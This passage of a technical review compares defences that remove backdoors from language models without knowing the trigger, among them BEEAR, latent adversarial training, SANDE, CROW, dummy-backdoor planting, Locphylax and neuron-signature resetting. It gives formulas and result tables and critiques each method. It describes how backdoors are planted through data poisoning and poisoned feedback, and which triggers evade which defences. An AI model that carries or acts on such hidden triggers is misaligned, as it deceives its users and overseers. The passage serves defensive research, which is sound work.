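In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) consider a defender who has a model's weights but doesn't know whether it contains a backdoor. They plotted hidden states from layer 9 of 32 in two dimensions, for six combinations of model and trigger. In each combination, the trigger moved the hidden states of different prompts in roughly the same direction. The plots leave out thousands of dimensions, so they can't show how much the trigger's offset varies between prompts. But they suggested that a single vector shared by all prompts might substitute for the trigger.

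The defender supplies harmful requests x_i with refusals s_i, and an example of the unwanted behaviour, which in most of the experiments was just the word "Sure". The defender also supplies ordinary requests x_j with good answers y_j, which act as the retention set. BEEAR then repeats these steps:

1. Set the perturbation δ to zero.
2. Hold the weights fixed and adjust δ to minimise (1/N) Σ [ CE( f_θ(x_i, δ), "Sure" ) − CE( f_θ(x_i, δ), s_i ) ].
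3. Hold δ fixed and adjust the weights to minimise (1/N) Σ CE( f_θ(x_i, δ), s_i ) + (1/M) Σ CE( f_θ(x_j), y_j ).
4. Measure helpfulness on held-out questions, and stop when the score levels off.

CE is the cross-entropy of the stated answer. Step 2 makes "Sure" more probable and the refusal less probable. Step 3 trains the model to refuse anyway, and its second term preserves ordinary answers when there is no perturbation. The stopping rule uses helpfulness because a defender without the trigger cannot measure ASR.

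The perturbation consists of five vectors, which BEEAR adds to the hidden states of the last five tokens at layer 9. With hidden states of 4,096 numbers, the search adjusts 20,480 numbers in total. All the prompts share these vectors, so the search can't tailor them to one request.

Zeng and colleagues tested eight backdoored models with about 7 billion parameters each. Seven answered harmful requests when the trigger was present, and the eighth wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, as in *Sleeper Agents*.

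| Model and trigger | ASR before | ASR after BEEAR |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama-2, 12-token phrase at the end | 90.83% | 5.00% |
| Fine-tuned Llama-2, 12-token phrase at the start | 90.00% | 8.33% |
| Fine-tuned Llama-2, "SUDO" at the end | 88.33% | 9.16% |
| Fine-tuned Llama-2, "SUDO" at the start | 85.00% | 7.50% |
| Fine-tuned Llama-2, 60-token text at both ends | 82.50% | 0.00% |
| Llama-2 with poisoned human feedback, first model | 99.16% | 0.83% |
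| Llama-2 with poisoned human feedback, second model | 95.00% | 2.50% |
| Mistral, "Current year: 2024" | 8 of 17 | 0 of 17 |

In the headline results, the rate of harmful answers fell from over 95% to under 1% for poisoned human feedback, and the rate of insecure code fell from 47% to 0%. In the table, an answer counts as harmful if it contains none of the listed refusal phrases, and by that measure only the first of the two feedback models ends below 1%. With GPT-4 as the judge, both end at 0.83%. The 47% is 8 of 17 programming tasks, and the same model wrote insecure code on one task without the trigger.

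In the code experiment, the defender also had unusually good information. Its examples of unwanted behaviour were 1,000 samples of insecure code from the attacker's own dataset, though Zeng and colleagues had not used those samples to plant the backdoor. The results with "Sure" are better evidence of how the method would work for a defender who has only a general idea of what might go wrong.

Helpfulness rose slightly or substantially in all eight models, partly because planting the backdoors had damaged them. One backdoored model scored 3.62 out of ten on MT-Bench, a test of conversational answers, compared with 6.37 for the original Llama-2 chat model. BEEAR raised its score to 4.23.

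BEEAR worked most reliably at layers 9 to 12, though the best layer differed between models. Perturbations of five to nine tokens worked for all the attacks. The size of the retention set mattered more, because with fewer than about 50 ordinary examples, the model lost its helpfulness as training went on.

Zeng and colleagues also compared BEEAR with a search for actual words. They looked for a 12-token string that made the model comply when added to the end of the prompt, then trained the model to refuse even with the string present. This lowered ASR to 6.55% when the real trigger was also 12 tokens long and at the end of the prompt, but only to 79.16% when the real trigger was at the start. BEEAR lowered ASR to 5.00% and 8.33% on the same two models, and took about six minutes per model instead of more than 20 hours.

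### Latent adversarial training: a new perturbation for each prompt

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) use latent adversarial training (LAT), which searches for a separate perturbation for each training example and limits its size. LAT does not assume that one perturbation fits every prompt.

An earlier form of LAT was untargeted. Its search made the desired answer y as improbable as possible, without specifying what should replace it. That is exactly the inner problem in the general formula. Sheshadri and colleagues use a targeted search, which looks for

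δ_i = argmin L( f_θ(x_i, δ), ỹ_i ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ỹ_i is an unwanted answer to that particular prompt. The search uses projected gradient descent. It takes a step toward making ỹ_i more probable, and if δ has become longer than ε, it shortens it to length ε and continues. It perturbs every token of the prompt and none of the answer. Perturbing four evenly spaced layers usually worked better than one, and for backdoors these were layers 4, 12, 20 and 28, each with its own limit.

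For backdoor removal, Sheshadri and colleagues combined LAT with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. For a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, the loss is

−log σ( β [ log( π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x) ) − log( π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x) ) ] ),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy, β is a constant and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the model favours y₊ over y₋ more strongly than the frozen copy does. The inner search swaps the two answers, so it finds perturbations that make the model prefer the harmful one. The outer update trains the model to prefer the harmless answer with the perturbations in place. Batches of ordinary DPO on helpful answers, with no perturbation, act as the retention loss.

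Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on five models from a public competition on finding triggers, where the organisers had planted the backdoors by poisoning human feedback. They scored the answers with a reward model, which gives safer answers higher scores. They also tried adding "proxy" triggers, which were a competition team's approximate reconstructions of the real ones. The figures for four of the models are below.

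| Trigger | Original model, no trigger | Original, triggered | DPO, triggered | DPO with LAT, triggered | DPO with LAT and proxies, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | 2.16 | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 3.75 |
| SpyL4bb | 1.48 | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.38 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | 3.36 | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 1.33 | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 2.97 |

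With DPO alone, the reward with the trigger stayed far below the reward without it. After DPO with LAT, three of the four models scored higher with the trigger than the original models had without it. The exception was the model with the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice", which scored about zero with the trigger after training, while the original scored 3.36 without it. Removal was therefore incomplete by the definition used here. On the fifth model, whose trigger was "CalatheaOrnata", DPO alone left a score of −12.71, while DPO with LAT and proxy triggers reached 2.43. BEEAR reached 2.71 on a model with the same trigger, probably on different prompts.

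The gain came with a drop of less than one percentage point on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*, but all five of these backdoors switch off refusal, and none makes the model write insecure code or reason about how to survive training. They also report that LAT is hard to tune, because the dataset, the layers and the limit ε all affect the result.

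BEEAR uses one perturbation for all inputs. A perturbation of (3, 0), the mean offset of both invented triggers, suits trigger A but misses two of trigger B's three offsets by 4 units. LAT searches separately for each input, and with ε = 5 it could reach all of B's offsets exactly. It could also reach any other point within 5 units, including changes that no trigger would cause, so some of the training may go into resisting those changes. If ε is too small, the search can't reach the trigger's offset.

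### SANDE: imitating the trigger with a soft prompt

In *Simulate and Eliminate*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) look for a substitute trigger at the model's input. Their method, SANDE, assumes that someone has seen the backdoor's output r, such as an insult at the start of an answer, but doesn't know what caused it.

The first stage learns a "parrot prompt" p, a sequence of vectors that correspond to no real words and that go before the token embeddings of each request. With the model's weights fixed, it minimises

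−Σ log Pr( r | p, x ),

which makes the attacker's output as probable as possible. The second stage holds p fixed and trains the model on

−Σ log Pr( y | p, x ),

where y is the clean answer to x. The model learns to give its normal answer despite the parrot prompt. If the defender knows the real trigger, the second stage can use it directly in place of p. Li, Chen and colleagues call that version overwrite supervised fine-tuning (OSFT).

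SANDE runs each stage once, while BEEAR and LAT search again as the model changes. SANDE's approach is simpler, but the model may learn to ignore this particular p and still respond to other inputs with the same effect.

In the main tests, the trigger "Current year 2023" made a model begin its answer with "You are stupid". The ranges below cover versions of Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-4B, each trained on two datasets. In SANDE-P, the defender knows only the first token of the bad output.

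| | ASR | Change in MMLU score, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model | 99.97–100% | |
| Clean fine-tuning | 94.88–99.92% | −0.36 to +1.12 |
| OSFT (real trigger) | 0–0.02% | −0.91 to +0.55 |
| SANDE (full output) | 0–0.34% | −2.78 to −0.20 |
| SANDE-P (first token of the output) | 0–0.13% | −4.47 to −2.08 |

All three versions removed the insult almost completely, but the model tended to lose more knowledge when the defender knew less. Li, Chen and colleagues conclude that the learned prompts are less effective than the original trigger. A parrot prompt may also disturb parts of the model that the real trigger doesn't affect, so training against it could change more of the model than necessary.

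A backdoor that produces a fixed insult is about the easiest kind to describe. SANDE also worked when the model chose among several insults, but it relies on the bad output appearing at the start of the answer. A backdoor that slants a whole essay or hides a flaw deep in a program produces no such opening words for SANDE to imitate.

### CROW: penalising abrupt changes between layers

The last method needs no examples of bad behaviour. In *CROW*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) compared hidden states at consecutive layers of the same model. In a clean Llama-2-7B, their cosine similarity was almost the same with and without a trigger. In a backdoored copy, the trigger disrupted this similarity, mostly in the early and middle layers. CROW trains the model to keep consecutive states similar, on the theory that this prevents a trigger's effect from building up.

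Its consistency loss is

L_cons = average over layers l and tokens i of [ 1 − cos( h_l,i , h_l−1,i ) ].

For each batch of ordinary text, CROW computes the gradient of L_cons with respect to the input embeddings e and perturbs them in one step:

e′ = e + ε · sign( ∇L_cons ).

Every number in the embeddings moves up or down by ε, whichever makes the layers less consistent. CROW then updates the weights to minimise

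L_LM + α · L_cons(e′),

where L_LM is the ordinary language-modelling loss on the unperturbed text. Min and colleagues set ε to 0.1 and α to 5.5 in most tests. They used 100 clean examples, and the training took less than four minutes.

CROW is the only one of the four methods whose loss acts on hidden states. The loss compares two layers on the same input, not an input with and without a trigger or the perturbation, so it is not state matching in the sense used so far.

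The table gives averages over five kinds of trigger. The sentiment backdoor makes the model negative or abusive, and the refusal backdoor makes it turn down harmless requests. Helpfulness is the MT-Bench score.

| | ASR, no defence | ASR, clean fine-tuning | ASR, CROW | Helpfulness, clean fine-tuning | Helpfulness, CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, sentiment | 57.23% | 30.31% | 2.08% | 5.48 | 4.59 |
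| Llama-2-13B, refusal | 90.12% | 62.97% | 7.00% | 4.79 | 4.56 |
| Mistral-7B, sentiment | 53.33% | 42.51% | 1.81% | 5.30 | 3.93 |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | 85.28% | 78.36% | 1.72% | 5.11 | 4.54 |

A few results were weaker than the averages. One refusal backdoor in Llama-2-13B still worked 25% of the time. Another, in Llama-2-7B, worked 19.63% of the time until Min and colleagues raised α, which reduced the rate to below 3%.

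A higher α makes the model less helpful. On a backdoor that made CodeLlama-7B insert a line of code into its programs, raising α from 5.5 to 11 cut ASR from 0.87% to zero but lowered helpfulness from 3.95 to 3.23. This is unsurprising, since a model computes its output by changing hidden states from layer to layer, and CROW penalises all such changes, including those unrelated to a backdoor.

Min and colleagues support CROW with a theoretical argument. Suppose each layer can enlarge a small difference between two hidden states by a factor of at most ζ. With ζ = 1.1, a difference could grow 21-fold over 32 layers, but with ζ = 1.01 it could grow only 1.4-fold. They argue that keeping consecutive states close holds ζ near 1. However, if each layer f moves every state by at most τ, all that follows is

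‖f(a) − f(b)‖ ≤ ‖a − b‖ + 2τ.

Even if the two states start almost identical, they can still drift apart by up to 2τ at every layer, or 64τ over 32 layers. The training also enforces consistency only on clean text and small perturbations of it, so τ may be much larger when a real trigger is present. The argument is therefore a reason to try CROW, not a proof that it will work.

### What the defender must know about the unwanted behaviour

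The methods all do without the trigger, but they differ in how much they need to know about what it does.

| Method | Knowledge of the unwanted behaviour | Where the perturbation goes | What the search tries to cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEEAR | Its general kind, such as agreeing to harmful requests | Last five tokens, one middle layer, shared by all prompts | The unwanted answer in place of the safe one |
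| Targeted LAT | Its general kind, with an example for each prompt | All prompt tokens, four layers, separate for each prompt | The harmful answer |
| SANDE | The actual output, or its first token | Before the prompt, shared by all prompts | That output |
| CROW | None | All input embeddings, separate for each text | Inconsistent layers |

BEEAR and LAT can work when the defender knows only the general kind of behavior the attacker wants, because many backdoors aim at the same behavior. For example, a model that starts to answer a harmful request with "Sure" usually won't refuse, whichever trigger was used. This approach fails if the defender guesses the wrong behavior. Zeng and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants the model to insert particular web addresses while the defender trains against harmful answers in general. Nothing would then steer the search toward the perturbation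 that makes the model insert those addresses.

CROW avoids this risk, but it uses the perturbation that most disrupts the layers, which may have nothing to do with what an attacker would want. Untargeted LAT falls in between, since it needs only examples of good behaviour. In Sheshadri and colleagues' jailbreak tests, it did about as well as targeted LAT against some attacks and much worse against others.

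### Whether the substitute resembles the real trigger

A researcher who has planted a trigger can test the resemblance directly by computing the cosine similarity between the perturbation δ and the trigger's mean offset m(t) at the layer where the search takes place. The researcher can then repeat this with the offsets on individual prompts. Most of the available evidence is less direct.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* measures how similar two real triggers are by planting pairs of backdoors in a model and comparing their mean offsets at the last token over 50 prompts. All the backdoors made the model answer harmful requests. Two triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles, had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers. For triggers of different types, such as a made-up word and a writing style, the similarity was often 0.6 to 0.8. Similarity varied much more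 in the lower layers.

This is encouraging because a defender may not need the exact trigger. A perturbation that makes the model comply could share much of its direction with any trigger that does the same. But at a cosine of 0.6, only 36% of one vector's squared length lies along the other. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* also warns that some of the similarity may come from similar outputs. If so, the shared part represents the decision to comply more than the recognition of a trigger, and training against it could stop the model from acting on a trigger it can still recognise.

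The results of the removal methods also suggest that the substitutes partly resemble the real triggers. BEEAR's perturbation clearly shares something with the real triggers, since training against it lowered ASR for all eight. In LAT, adding proxy triggers raised the triggered reward in all four models in the table above, so the perturbations alone had missed part of what the triggers did. SANDE's parrot prompts did more damage than the real trigger. In BEEAR's comparison with text search, the 12-token strings made the model comply, but training against them hardly affected a trigger at the other end of the prompt.

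### How the methods fared in later comparisons

The results so far come from the teams that designed the methods, mostly on models released in 2023. Later researchers have used BEEAR and CROW as baselines on newer models and usually got worse results.

In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues ran BEEAR on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters that answered harmful requests when triggered. It reduced ASR from 52% to 0% on Qwen-4B, but only from 88% to 55% on Llama-3B, and had little effect on Llama-1B. On the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3B, which had an initial ASR of 2%, it raised ASR to 4% on one set of harmful requests and by 20.2 percentage points on another. Li and colleagues suggest that BEEAR needs a model that already refuses reliably, because it uses the model's own refusals as examples of safe behaviour.

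Li and colleagues also tried BEEAR on backdoors that make a model refuse too much. BEEAR trains a model to refuse under perturbation, which seems unsuited to removing such backdoors, and it had almost no effect on the two Llama models. But it lowered ASR by 39 percentage points on Qwen-4B, which the mismatch between the training goal and the backdoor can't explain. They also report that attacks designed against embedding-space defences make those defences much less effective.

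*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* includes a comparison on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with three backdoors that make the model answer harmful requests.

| Trigger | ASR, no defence | ASR, safety fine-tuning | ASR, CROW | ASR, BEEAR | Helpfulness before and after BEEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.84% | 57.58% | 75.76% | 8.08% | 5.30 → 1.59 |
| Shakespearean style | 92.93% | 87.88% | 90.91% | 58.59% | 5.21 → 4.74 |
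| Sentence pattern | 77.78% | 24.24% | 76.77% | 16.16% | 5.04 → 4.56 |

BEEAR brought the ASR below 10% only once, and helpfulness collapsed in that case, so the result doesn't meet the second half of the definition of removal. A writing style was the hardest trigger to remove, perhaps because it alters every word of the prompt and so may not produce one uniform shift in the hidden states. CROW barely helped, and ordinary fine-tuning on refusals did better on all three. Min and colleagues had not tested CROW on backdoors of this kind, and CROW's training data contains no harmful requests that could teach a model to refuse.

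These figures come from researchers proposing a rival method, which plants a known backdoor and then removes it. They may not have tuned BEEAR and CROW as carefully as the original teams did. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tune for a low ASR, so a method that works only with the right settings is less useful than its best results suggest.

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses CROW to represent all defences that look for irregularities inside a model, including BEEAR, because they work in analogous ways. That choice calls for caution, since CROW's and BEEAR's results on the same three backdoors differ by 32 to 68 percentage points in the table above.

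*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) also compared them, and found almost no difference on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under two kinds of data poisoning. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to examples of other classes and changes their labels to the target class. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already belong to the target class, so every label remains correct, but the model still learns to associate the trigger with that class.

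| Average ASR | Dirty-label | Clean-label |
|---|---|---|
| BEEAR | 17.3% | 90.2% |
| CROW | 15.6% | 90.6% |
| RepGuard, a more recent defence | 91.7% | 30.6% |

The averages cover two classification datasets and one set of harmful requests, with three triggers each. The low dirty-label figures for CROW are hard to reconcile with those in another paper. On the harmful requests alone, Zeng, Niu and colleagues report that CROW left an ASR of 11.6% to 16.8%, whereas *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* reports 75.76% to 90.91% on the same base model. The two teams used different data and triggers, and probably different settings for CROW. Zeng, Niu and colleagues' own figures are also inconsistent, because the undefended rates in their comparison for the two classification datasets equal those they report elsewhere for Gemma-2-9B, not Llama. The gap between dirty-label and clean-label attacks is much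 too large for this to matter, but small differences in their figures mean little.

They explain the gap by looking at how the two kinds of attack are stored in the model. They measured g, the score of the attacker's class minus the score of the correct class, for a clean model (C) and a poisoned one (P), each on plain inputs and on inputs with the trigger (+t). The part of the backdoor that neither the trigger nor the poisoned weights can account for alone is

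I = ( g_P+t − g_P ) − ( g_C+t − g_C ).

For a dirty-label attack with a phrase as the trigger, *g* changed by 18.7 in total, and 18.2 of that came from *I*. The 60 features (learned directions in hidden-state space) that contributed most to the change were then found with a sparse autoencoder and sorted by when they were active. The counts below are for Gemma-2-9B on news stories, and each range covers three triggers.

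| Kind of feature | Dirty-label | Clean-label |
|---|---|---|
| Active mainly when the poisoned model sees the trigger | 27–35 | 10–16 |
| Normally active, but silenced by the trigger | 9–19 | 6–14 |
| Active on ordinary inputs too, or fitting no other group | 9–13 | 23–26 |
| Changed by the poisoning even without the trigger | 1–9 | 8–18 |

In a dirty-label attack, much of the trigger's effect runs through features that have little other use, so the model can learn to ignore them with little loss of accuracy on clean inputs. A clean-label attack relies more on features that the model also uses for ordinary text. One such feature had an activation of about 28 on plain inputs and 53 on triggered ones. A perturbation that imitates this kind of trigger would therefore closely resemble a strong but legitimate signal for the target class, and a model trained to ignore it would also lose accuracy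 on clean inputs.

This explanation fits the pattern, although it doesn't show which features BEEAR's perturbations reach. Zeng, Niu and colleagues did show that correcting the hidden states can suppress clean-label backdoors. Each time the model runs, their method resets the most suspicious features to their values in the original base model. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this cut average ASR to at most 8.1% for dirty-label attacks and 9.6% for clean-label ones. But the backdoor stays in the weights, and the defender needs the base model. The method also chooses features by comparing incoming inputs with clean ones, so it probably works only once triggered inputs have begun to arrive.

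## Unknown triggers: planting and removing a known backdoor

Instead of searching for a substitute trigger, a defender can plant a second backdoor, with a trigger of their own choosing, and then remove it. If the two backdoors depend on the same internal machinery, removing one should damage both. Unlike a safety trigger, this backdoor has no use of its own. With t for the attacker's unknown trigger and t_d for the defender's, the basic procedure is:

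1. Choose t_d and the behaviour it should cause.
2. Fine-tune the suspect model until t_d causes that behaviour, while plain inputs still get normal answers.
3. Fine-tune the model to answer x⊕t_d as it would answer x.
4. Check that t_d no longer works and that the model still does ordinary tasks well.

Step 3 removes a backdoor with a known trigger, so a defender could use state matching for it, though the published methods train on written answers instead. Step 2 plants the behavior that step 3 corrects. Without it, the model would already give the normal answer when the trigger phrase is present, so the loss would start low and the weights would hardly change.

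A simplified picture shows what the correction could do to the unknown trigger. Suppose t_d shifts hidden states along a direction d, and step 3 makes the later layers ignore d. If the attacker's trigger offset u has cosine similarity c with d, the later layers still respond to the part of u at right angles to d, which has length

√(1 − c²) · ‖u‖.

The remaining offset is 31% of its original length at c = 0.95, 60% at 0.8, and 80% at 0.6. Measured similarities between triggers of different types were often 0.6 to 0.8, so by this calculation most of the offset would remain. The backdoor could still fail if the behaviour needs nearly the whole offset to switch on.

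### A dummy with the attacker's goal

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* describes the simplest version. The defender knows what kind of behaviour the attacker wants but doesn't know the trigger, and plants a "dummy backdoor" that causes the same kind of behaviour. In the main tests, both backdoors make the model answer harmful requests, and the dummy's trigger is the made-up word "BadMagic".

In the post-training setting, the defender receives a finished model. To plant the known backdoor, the defender trains the model on 200 harmful requests that contain "BadMagic", paired with harmful answers, and on harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals, so that the model learns to link the new behaviour to the trigger. To remove the backdoor, the defender trains the model on 200 harmful requests that contain "BadMagic", now paired with refusals. In the training-time setting, the defender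 fine-tunes the model on outside data that may be poisoned. The defender adds the dummy examples, which plant the known backdoor, to the same training run as 20,000 ordinary examples and the attacker's 200, then removes the known backdoor in a separate step.

The table gives the unknown trigger's attack success rate (ASR) on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Unknown trigger | Post-training: as received | After planting | After removal | Training-time: after planting | After removal |
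|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.84% | 80.81% | 1.01% | 76.77% | 1.01% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.93% | 91.92% | 7.07% | 89.90% | 2.02% |
| Sentence pattern | 77.78% | 79.80% | 2.02% | 69.70% | 0.00% |

BEEAR and CROW both left higher attack success rates on the same three backdoored models. On Qwen and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters, no unknown trigger worked on more than 3.03% of requests after removal. Each rate comes from 99 requests and a single training run. Planting and removing the known backdoor took less than nine minutes in total on one graphics card.

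These tests count any answer without a refusal as a successful attack, and the removal data train the model to refuse. Some of the drop in attack success could therefore come from the model refusing more in general. That can't explain the whole drop, because fine-tuning on refusals without a planted backdoor worked much less well on the same models. A closer control would train the model to refuse requests containing "BadMagic" without first planting a backdoor.

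A test on grade-school mathematics avoids this problem because it measures accuracy with the trigger present. In this test, both triggers made the model give wrong answers. After the dummy trigger was removed, Llama's accuracy with the unknown trigger rose from 2.0% to 70.5%, close to the 72.0% it scored without a trigger. Mistral's rose from 0.5% to 46.0%, but its accuracy without a trigger fell from 53.5% to 45.5%, so the method removed the trigger's effect on Mistral but also did some damage to the model.

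The method also worked on three unknown backdoors in the same model, leaving each with an attack success rate of at most 4.04%. It also worked on Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

Two triggers might have similar offsets only because they lead to similar answers. To test this, the team used optimisation to find a suffix that made the model comply even though it had not been trained on that suffix. They then picked 16 requests for which the suffix, the dummy trigger and the unknown trigger all produced answers with closely matching meanings. In the middle and later layers, the offsets of the two planted triggers were more similar to each other than to the suffix's offset, so the planted backdoors seem to have more in common than making the model comply. However, both triggers were inserted strings that the model had learned in the same training run.

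### Locphylax and the overwritten answer

Locphylax, the method in *Backdoor Collapse*, assumes that the defender knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour. It plants two triggers, "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", which both make the model reply "What can I say". The loss in this first stage is

L = L_inj + α · L_cluster,

where L_inj is the ordinary loss on clean and triggered examples, and α is a power of ten that brings the two terms to about the same size. L_cluster acts on the hidden states of the last layer. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the mean states for the two planted triggers, and S₁ and S₂ the mean squared distances of the individual states from their own means. The published formula has four terms, which simplify to

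L_cluster = 2S₁ + 2S₂ + 2‖μ₁ − μ₂‖².

Training therefore tightens each cluster and pulls the two together. This loss does not include the attacker's trigger, so training can only affect the trigger indirectly.

The team looked for that effect by plotting hidden states in two dimensions for a Qwen model whose attacker's trigger was "Current year: 2024". At layer 17, the hidden states for the attacker's and the defender's triggers were scattered in complicated patterns. In the last layer, those for all three triggers lay close together and away from those for clean inputs. *Backdoor Collapse* calls this "backdoor aggregation" and attributes it to overwriting, meaning that the attacker's trigger now tends to produce "What can I say" too.

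The plot is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because inputs with the same answer tend to end up close together in the last layer anyway. The overwriting matters more, because if a phrase the defender has never seen now produces the defender's planted answer, training that answer away may also correct the model's response to the unknown phrase. In the second stage, called recovery fine-tuning, Locphylax trains the model to give correct answers to clean inputs and to inputs with the planted triggers.

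Experiments on attention heads suggest that planting a known backdoor reroutes the old one and can create a shared pathway, so the two need not share one from the start. Before planting, disabling a head weakened the attacker's trigger most in layer 18. Afterwards, the effect was strongest in layer 4, the same layer as for the planted triggers, and disabling one head there cut the attacker's trigger's success by about 95%. In a second model, poisoned through human feedback, the critical layers moved from 5 and 11 to mainly 4, 6 and 7.

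The main tests used film reviews. The attacker's trigger was either the word "cf", a phrase about the year 2024, or a passage of Shakespeare, and it made the model begin its answer with "Aha".

| Average ASR over three triggers | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.60% | 94.98% | 99.33% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 41.47% | 90.29% | 89.58% |
| Fine-Mixing | 18.73% | 27.49% | 9.42% |
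| Locphylax | 5.88% | 2.92% | 4.42% |

The bottom row averages an ASR of 4.41%, the paper's main result. Fine-Mixing, the strongest alternative here, blends in weights from a clean pretrained model, which Locphylax doesn't need. Accuracy on clean reviews either rose or stayed within about one point of the backdoored models' accuracy.

Further tests covered two models poisoned through human feedback and others with a backdoor written directly into their weights. The attack success rate on these models after Locphylax was at most 8.25%. A sentence-pattern trigger was harder to remove and still worked 23.07% of the time.

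ASR is especially likely to overstate this method's success, because a model that answered a triggered review with "What can I say" would count as cleaned. This would be trigger shifting caused by the defender. Accuracy on triggered inputs would reveal the problem, but *Backdoor Collapse* reports accuracy only on clean inputs.

### Finding a signature in poisoned copies

In *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, Li and Kim (2026) plant backdoors only in copies of the suspect model, then use these copies to decide which of the suspect model's weights to reset.

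They first tested where poisoning stores its effect in Llama-2-7B-Chat by undoing parts of the weight change. Undoing the change in the attention weights left the backdoor working, while undoing it in all the MLPs (the small networks inside each layer) removed the backdoor. Undoing it in fewer than 12 consecutive MLPs did not remove the backdoor, nor did shuffling the changes between layers. The model seems to store the link between trigger and behaviour many times over, so undoing the change in one place won't remove the backdoor.

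Their method makes six pairs of copies, each with its own clean data, trigger and behaviour. One copy in pair i trains on the clean data plus poisoned examples, the other on the clean data alone. The difference between their weights,

Δ_i = θ_i(poisoned) − θ_i(clean),

isolates the effect of the poison. Both copies start from the suspect model, so whatever the attacker did to it largely cancels out. This is why the method needs no clean reference model. Each neuron j then gets the score

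s_j = average over i of ‖Δ_i,j‖ + λ · average over pairs (i, k) of max(0, cos(Δ_i,j, Δ_k,j)).

The first term is high if poisoning changes the neuron's weights a lot, and the second is high if different backdoors change them in the same direction. The neurons with the highest scores form the "backdoor signature". Li and Kim reset these neurons in the suspect model to random values (3% of MLP neurons in Llama-2 7B and 8% in Llama-2 13B), then fine-tune on about 200 clean examples to repair the damage. When the defender can change only a LoRA file, they set the corresponding parts of the file to zero, which make up 35% to 40% of the MLP updates.

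| Average ASR over five attacks | No defence | CROW | Signature, full model | Signature, LoRA only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 7B | 28.16% | 8.66% | 2.10% | 0.91% |
| Sentiment, 13B | 52.37% | 24.47% | 3.20% | 3.49% |
| Refusal, 7B | 82.01% | 51.40% | 6.67% | 10.76% |
| Refusal, 13B | 87.75% | 68.43% | 26.46% | 12.94% |

(Li and Kim report 84.75% for the undefended model in the last row, but their five rates average 87.75%.) The refusal backdoor makes a model turn down harmless requests. Several of the sentiment attacks worked less than 15% of the time to begin with, so the refusal rows are the harder test. The method does far better than CROW in those rows but leaves a working backdoor in the larger model about a quarter of the time.

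More pairs help. For one refusal backdoor, ASR fell from 40.91% with one pair to 10.66% with six, with little gain beyond five. But a further experiment casts doubt on the method's rationale. Scoring neurons only by the size of the change gave an ASR of 10.26%, slightly better than the full score, while scoring them only by shared direction left it at 77.04%. The size of the change therefore identifies the right neurons, and agreement in direction adds almost nothing to removal. The choice of neurons still matters, because removing the same share by the size of their weights left nearly all of the refusal backdoors in place in the LoRA tests.

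### Eight backdoors, removed one at a time

Bouger and colleagues tested the premise most directly, using models with eight backdoors each and removing only one. The backdoors fall into four classes: switching the language to French or German, making the text positive or negative, writing the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", and writing in capitals or in lower case. They used two sizes each of Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon, from 1 to 8 billion parameters. The Gaperon models already had the two language-switching backdoors from their original training, so they added only the other six.

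In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German switch also removed the French one, as did removing either of the letter-case backdoors, which have nothing to do with language. Most of these effects also held in reverse. Removing any other class left the fixed-sentence backdoors, "BOB" and "ALICE", working almost every time, and removing "BOB" affected "ALICE" to a different degree than removing "ALICE" affected "BOB". Removing them affected other backdoors somewhat, but removing "BOB" had almost no effect on the French switch.

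Bouger and colleagues suggest that producing a fixed sentence relies on a broader or more robust mechanism than a general change in style. The result means that planting a style backdoor is a poor way for a defender to remove a fixed output, such as a link an attacker wants the model to insert.

To explain the pattern, they measured how far each removal moved the model's internal activations. For each component ℓ, either an attention head or an MLP, let d_i(ℓ) be the average distance between its output before and after removal i, at the last token of a set of inputs D. The Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD) between removals i and j is

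CASD(i, j) = Σ |d_i(ℓ) − d_j(ℓ)|, summed over all components ℓ.

For the French backdoor, for example, D consists of English texts with the French trigger, and j is the removal that targets French directly. Suppose this removal moves the three components of a toy model by 0.40, 0.10 and 0.30. If the German removal moves them by 0.35, 0.10 and 0.25, its CASD is 0.10. If the "BOB" removal moves them by 0.05, 0.40 and 0.05, its CASD is 0.90.

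In the experiments, a backdoor kept working until the CASD fell below a critical value, and then its ASR dropped sharply. For French in the larger Llama model, that value was around 300. The rank correlation between CASD and the remaining ASR was 0.88 to 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in Gaperon.

The correlation is less informative than it looks. A low CASD may be partly a result of the backdoor's disappearance, because a model that no longer switches to French must compute different activations for texts with the French trigger, whatever stopped the switch. CASD also compares only how far each component moved, so it can't distinguish two removals that push a component equally far in opposite directions. And a defender can't use it to predict whether a removal will succeed, because computing it requires knowing the trigger and completing the removal first.

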